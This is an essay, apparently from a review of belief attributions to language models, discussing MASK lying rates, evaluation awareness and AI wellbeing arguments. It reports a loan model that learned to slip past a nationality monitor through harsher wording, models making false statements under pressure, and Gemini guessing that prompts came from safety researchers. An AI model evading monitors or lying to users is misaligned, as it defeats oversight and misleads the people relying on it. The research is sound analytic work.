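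Beckmann and Butlin therefore consider treating each persona within an instance as a separate mind. Another option is to treat the mechanisms behind a persona as a single mind that appears in many conversations. The main objection to dividing an instance is that a new persona can still draw on everything that happened under the old one, much as Phineas Gage kept his memories after an iron rod went through his brain and changed his personality. They leave the matter open. The answer may differ from one belief to another. The location of the pills remains available after a change of persona, so the instance seems to be what holds that belief, but a belief about what the system itself is may belong to the persona.

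### From behaviour to an inner state

Smith and colleagues discuss a model that Farquhar and colleagues (2025) trained to assess loan applications. The model summarised each application, and another instance read the summary and made the decision. Training rewarded the system for favouring applicants of certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any summary that mentioned nationality. The model learned to describe the other applicants in more critical language. Training may only have given it a habit of describing some people more harshly, without any state that represents the monitor. If so, it would claim too much to say that the model concealed its reasons because it believed the monitor would catch it. Smith and colleagues expect the habit is the better explanation, because the training was so narrow, but they say finding out would take further investigation.

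They compare such cases with deception in animals. A stick insect deceives predators by its shape. A dog that wants to play in the garden may whine as though it needed the toilet, perhaps only because whining has got it outside before. A poker player bluffs because of what she expects her opponent to think, which requires a belief about another mind. We can test whether the dog has such a belief by watching what it does when its owner is obviously sceptical. If it keeps whining in the same way, it has probably just learned a habit. We could test the loan model similarly by telling it that the monitor now penalises harsh language instead. If the summaries stayed the same, a belief about the monitor would not help explain them.

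Even flexible behaviour may not come from a single inner state. A chess program that searches through possible moves may often play discovered attacks, in which one piece moves out of the way so that another can attack. An opponent can use this pattern to predict the program's moves, though the program may have no state that represents discovered attacks, because each one comes from a separate search. An interpretationist might say the program believes such attacks are worth playing. This claims too much if it leads an engineer to expect a single state that she can detect with a probe or switch off.

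### From belief to lying

People who hear that a machine believes something may conclude that it can lie. Ren and colleagues define lying as making a statement S that differs from one's belief B, with the intent of causing someone to believe S. They accept that a model with no beliefs could not lie in this sense.

MASK tests for lying by putting a model in a situation that encourages a false statement, such as writing a misleading press release. Another model extracts what the first one asserted, and a program compares this with the first model's answers to neutral questions. MASK has more than 1,500 such examples. Among the models tested, all from early 2025 or earlier, Grok 2 lied by this measure in 63 percent of examples, GPT-4o in 44.5 percent and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 26.6 percent.

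The comparison measures only part of what the definition requires. The model must still believe B under pressure, but B comes from a different conversation. The model must also intend to make someone believe S, but Ren and colleagues say that they built this intent into the examples and did not check for it separately. In one category, the instructions supply the relevant facts, so, as *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) notes, the benchmark does not elicit the model's beliefs.

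In one example from that category, the instructions cast the model as a secret service agent who guards classified documents under the White House and has reason to hide a security breach. The President then asks whether the documents are secure. Smith and colleagues gave this to Gemini 2.5 Pro, which began "I snap to attention, my posture ramrod straight" and assured him that they were. MASK would count this as dishonest. But Gemini wrote its answer like a scene from a novel, and Smith and colleagues doubt that it took itself to be speaking to a President. An actor who says the same line on stage is not lying, because he doesn't want the audience to believe it.

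Ren and colleagues followed up GPT-4o's statements by asking whether it had told the truth. They designed the question to remove the pressure, for example by taking the model out of its character. The model's answers agreed with the researchers' labels in 83.6 percent of cases, which suggests that it could recognise the statements as false, at least when asked. This is weak evidence about intent, because an actor would also agree after a play that his line was false.

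The opposite mistake is also possible. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini in its instructions that it was Qwen, a model from another company, it claimed to be Qwen and was very hard to persuade otherwise. When Gemini was playing MASK's characters, by contrast, telling it to stop role-playing almost always worked. Smith and colleagues suspect that the instruction to be Qwen changed what Gemini believed about itself, partly because telling it to "pretend" to be Qwen did not have the same effect. If so, its claim was false but sincere, and a researcher who called it a lie would have assumed that Gemini still held a belief it had lost.

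The evidence therefore supports saying that GPT-4o contradicted its neutral answers or the facts in its instructions in 44.5 percent of examples when pressured. That is still a serious problem for a company that lets a model write its press releases, because a false statement can mislead readers whether or not the model intended it to.

### From belief to moral standing

Hearers may also conclude that a machine with beliefs matters morally. *AI Wellbeing* argues that some language agents may already have wellbeing, meaning that things can go well or badly for them in a way that we ought to take into account. One version of the argument goes roughly as follows:

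1. The agent has beliefs and desires.
2. Other things being equal, things go better for a being when its desires are satisfied.
3. This does not depend on whether the being is conscious.
4. Therefore, things can go better or worse for the agent.

The paper also considers theories on which wellbeing consists of pleasure or of a list of goods. It argues that our uncertainty about whether machines have wellbeing should change how we treat them, but does not claim to have proved that any machine has it.

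Belief appears only in premise 1, and even that premise depends mainly on desire. Suppose nobody comes to the Smallville agent's Valentine's Day party. The agent's behaviour may show that it desired a successful party in Stalnaker's sense, because it was disposed to do what would bring one about. But the behaviour does not show that the failure was bad for the agent, because that claim depends on premises 2 and 3.

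"Desire" may also change its meaning between premises 1 and 2. People who find premise 2 plausible are probably thinking of human desires, whose frustration often hurts. A defender of premise 2 can answer that a frustrated desire can be bad for someone who never feels disappointed. If a woman's dearest wish is for her lost brother to be alive, and he dies without her ever finding out, many people would say this is bad for her. But she can feel things, so the example does not settle whether a frustrated desire would be bad for a being that had never felt anything.

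Someone who rejects the moral conclusion can therefore deny premise 2 or 3 and still accept that the agent has beliefs. Anyone who accepts the conclusion has to decide which entities to count. A thousand conversations might involve a thousand beings with wellbeing if each instance has its own desires, but only one if a persona is a single mind across all its conversations.

### Did the model believe it was being tested?

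Researchers who evaluate language models worry that a model may behave well only because it recognises the evaluation. Suppose a newspaper reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro "believed it was being tested" when it answered questions from MASK. Smith and colleagues provide relevant evidence.

Smith and colleagues showed several Google models the system prompts that set up MASK's scenarios and asked whether the models would be likely to encounter them in real use. They did the same with prompts that developers had written for real applications. All the models except Gemma judged most categories of MASK prompts much less plausible than the real ones. Because a yes-or-no question about realism could be leading, Smith and colleagues also asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to name the most probable job of the person who would give it each prompt. It very often named an AI safety researcher or another kind of AI researcher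 or engineer for the MASK prompts, but seldom for the real ones.

The table sets out what each function of the belief would require during the original task, and the strongest statement that the evidence supports.

| Function | What it would require | What the researchers observed | Strongest wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Representation | A state that is present during the task, marks it as a test and could be wrong | Answers to separate questions about the prompts; no measurement of such a state during the task | "When asked, it can tell most of these prompts from real ones" |
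| Inferential integration | Conclusions from "this is a test", and revision if there is good evidence that the situation is real | It found the prompts implausible and connected many of them with AI researchers | "When asked, it links these prompts with AI research" |
| Action production | Different behaviour because it takes the task to be a test | An answer written like fiction; no comparison that changed only whether the task seemed to be a test | "Some of its answers read like fiction" |

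The newspaper's claim goes beyond these statements in several ways. It takes a judgment about a prompt from one instance and attributes it to another, the one that had played the secret service agent. It also assumes that the instance playing the agent had considered whether the scenario was realistic. Smith and colleagues point out that a model may not think about this until someone asks.

The word "probable" can mislead as well. Suppose Gemini assigns a probability of 0.25 to the prompt's author being an AI safety researcher, and 0.05 to each of 15 other jobs. A safety researcher is the most probable author, but Gemini thinks it three times as likely that someone else wrote the prompt. A model in this state would give the answer that Smith and colleagues recorded without believing that a safety researcher was testing it.

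It is also unclear what the system would believe. It might take the scenario to be a test, a piece of fiction or just an unusual request. A system that thinks it is writing fiction might have the agent deceive the President because that makes a better story, while one that thinks its honesty is being tested might have the agent confess. Gemini's stage directions fit fiction at least as well as a test, so they may even count against the newspaper's wording.

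Researchers could gather better evidence by giving a model the same task several times, varying only the clues about whether it was real. They could look for an internal state that changed with those clues while the model was working, then alter that state and see whether the model's behaviour changed. If it did, and the model also revised its view when given good evidence that the task was real, a defender of a thin account could reasonably say that those instances believed they were being tested. Until then, it is more accurate to report that Gemini 2.5 Pro, when asked, often guessed that an AI researcher had written the prompts.

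### Choosing better words

Schwitzgebel's asterisk and Chalmers's prefix "quasi-" let researchers discuss a model's states without settling whether it has a mind. They work well in technical discussions where everyone knows the definitions, but the public may hear "quasi-belief" as "fake belief" or soon drop the prefix. They also don't prevent every overclaim. For example, "The model quasi-believed it was being tested" doesn't specify which instance, when, or on what evidence.

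Describing the tested function is more informative. *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* similarly treats having accurate beliefs as a trait like helpfulness or toxicity, and defines such traits by what a model tends to do, not by its internal states. A reader who knows this will not take its results as evidence of a stored representation. But plain descriptions are long, and people can dispute them too. In Jessica's dialogue, the speaker tries "subjective distributions", "belief-like representation", "risk representations" and "pseudo-probability representations", but someone in the audience objects to each one, and the talk runs out of time before the speaker can present the results.

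Jessica's readers disagreed about how much care is needed when using the word "belief". One thought the audience should allow that the speaker might be using it only as a model for making predictions. Another argued that the word makes people more likely to think of a language model as a person, and that problems with the more technical terms matter less because mostly specialists use them. Both have a point, because a sentence that is clear to decision theorists can mislead newspaper readers. A third suggested stating at the start of a paper that it borrows words such as "beliefs" from the study of people, and that models do not have beliefs in the same sense. This helps readers of the paper, but not people who see only a quotation from it.

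People can also avoid the vocabulary of belief. In *Talking About Large Language Models*, Shanahan (2022) warned that words such as "knows", "believes" and "thinks" make systems seem more human than they are, and recommended that people repeatedly remind themselves how the systems work. This reminder is more useful to someone about to confide in a chatbot than to a programmer who needs to predict a particular answer. Strategic deception is also hard to discuss without mentioning beliefs. Smith and colleagues suggest that researchers could measure only behaviour, for instance how a model responds to stronger or weaker signs that it is being evaluated. They think this may be promising, but it would not detect strategic deception as such.

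Stating the scope of a belief attribution is the easiest precaution and prevents the most mistakes. The speaker says which system has the belief, in what circumstances, and what they have observed it do. Without any special notation or theory of mind, the engineer in the hospital can tell the nurse, "If you ask the robot where the pills are, it will tell you where it last saw them. We haven't checked whether it goes there." If she later tests the other functions and the robot passes, she can say that it believes the pills are in the drawer, and the nurse can safely draw conclusions from that.

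### When refusing to say "believes" is the mistake

People can also go wrong by refusing an attribution that the evidence supports. Smith and colleagues describe a programmer who realises that Gemini is confused because it "thinks" she is managing her software packages with one tool when she is using another. She adds a note about this to her prompt and tries again. If she had told herself only that the model was predicting tokens, she would have had no particular reason to add the note.

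A recent experiment shows that belief can be a useful concept in research as well. *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026) starts from a psychological theory that a person's immediate thoughts stem from a few core beliefs, such as "I am incapable". The researchers trained ten models, with 1.7 to 70 billion parameters, only on immediate reactions that expressed one such belief. All ten then chose that belief 14 to 24 percentage points more often on kinds of questions the training had not covered.

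The effects went beyond what the models wrote about themselves. Models trained on reactions expressing incapability were about three to six times as likely as those trained on the opposite belief to answer "I don't know" to factual questions they could answer correctly. Models trained on reactions expressing worthlessness stated their own needs less often. Someone who saw the training data only as gloomy sentences would expect the models to write more of them, but would have little reason to expect more wrong answers about geography or history.

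The psychological theory predicted where the effects of training would spread, which is one of the main things people want from a belief attribution. The results don't show that the models felt worthless, and a shift of 14 to 24 points is far from a settled conviction. But a developer who refused to use the theory because models "don't really believe anything" might give a chatbot a modest personality and not think to check whether it had stopped answering questions it could answer.
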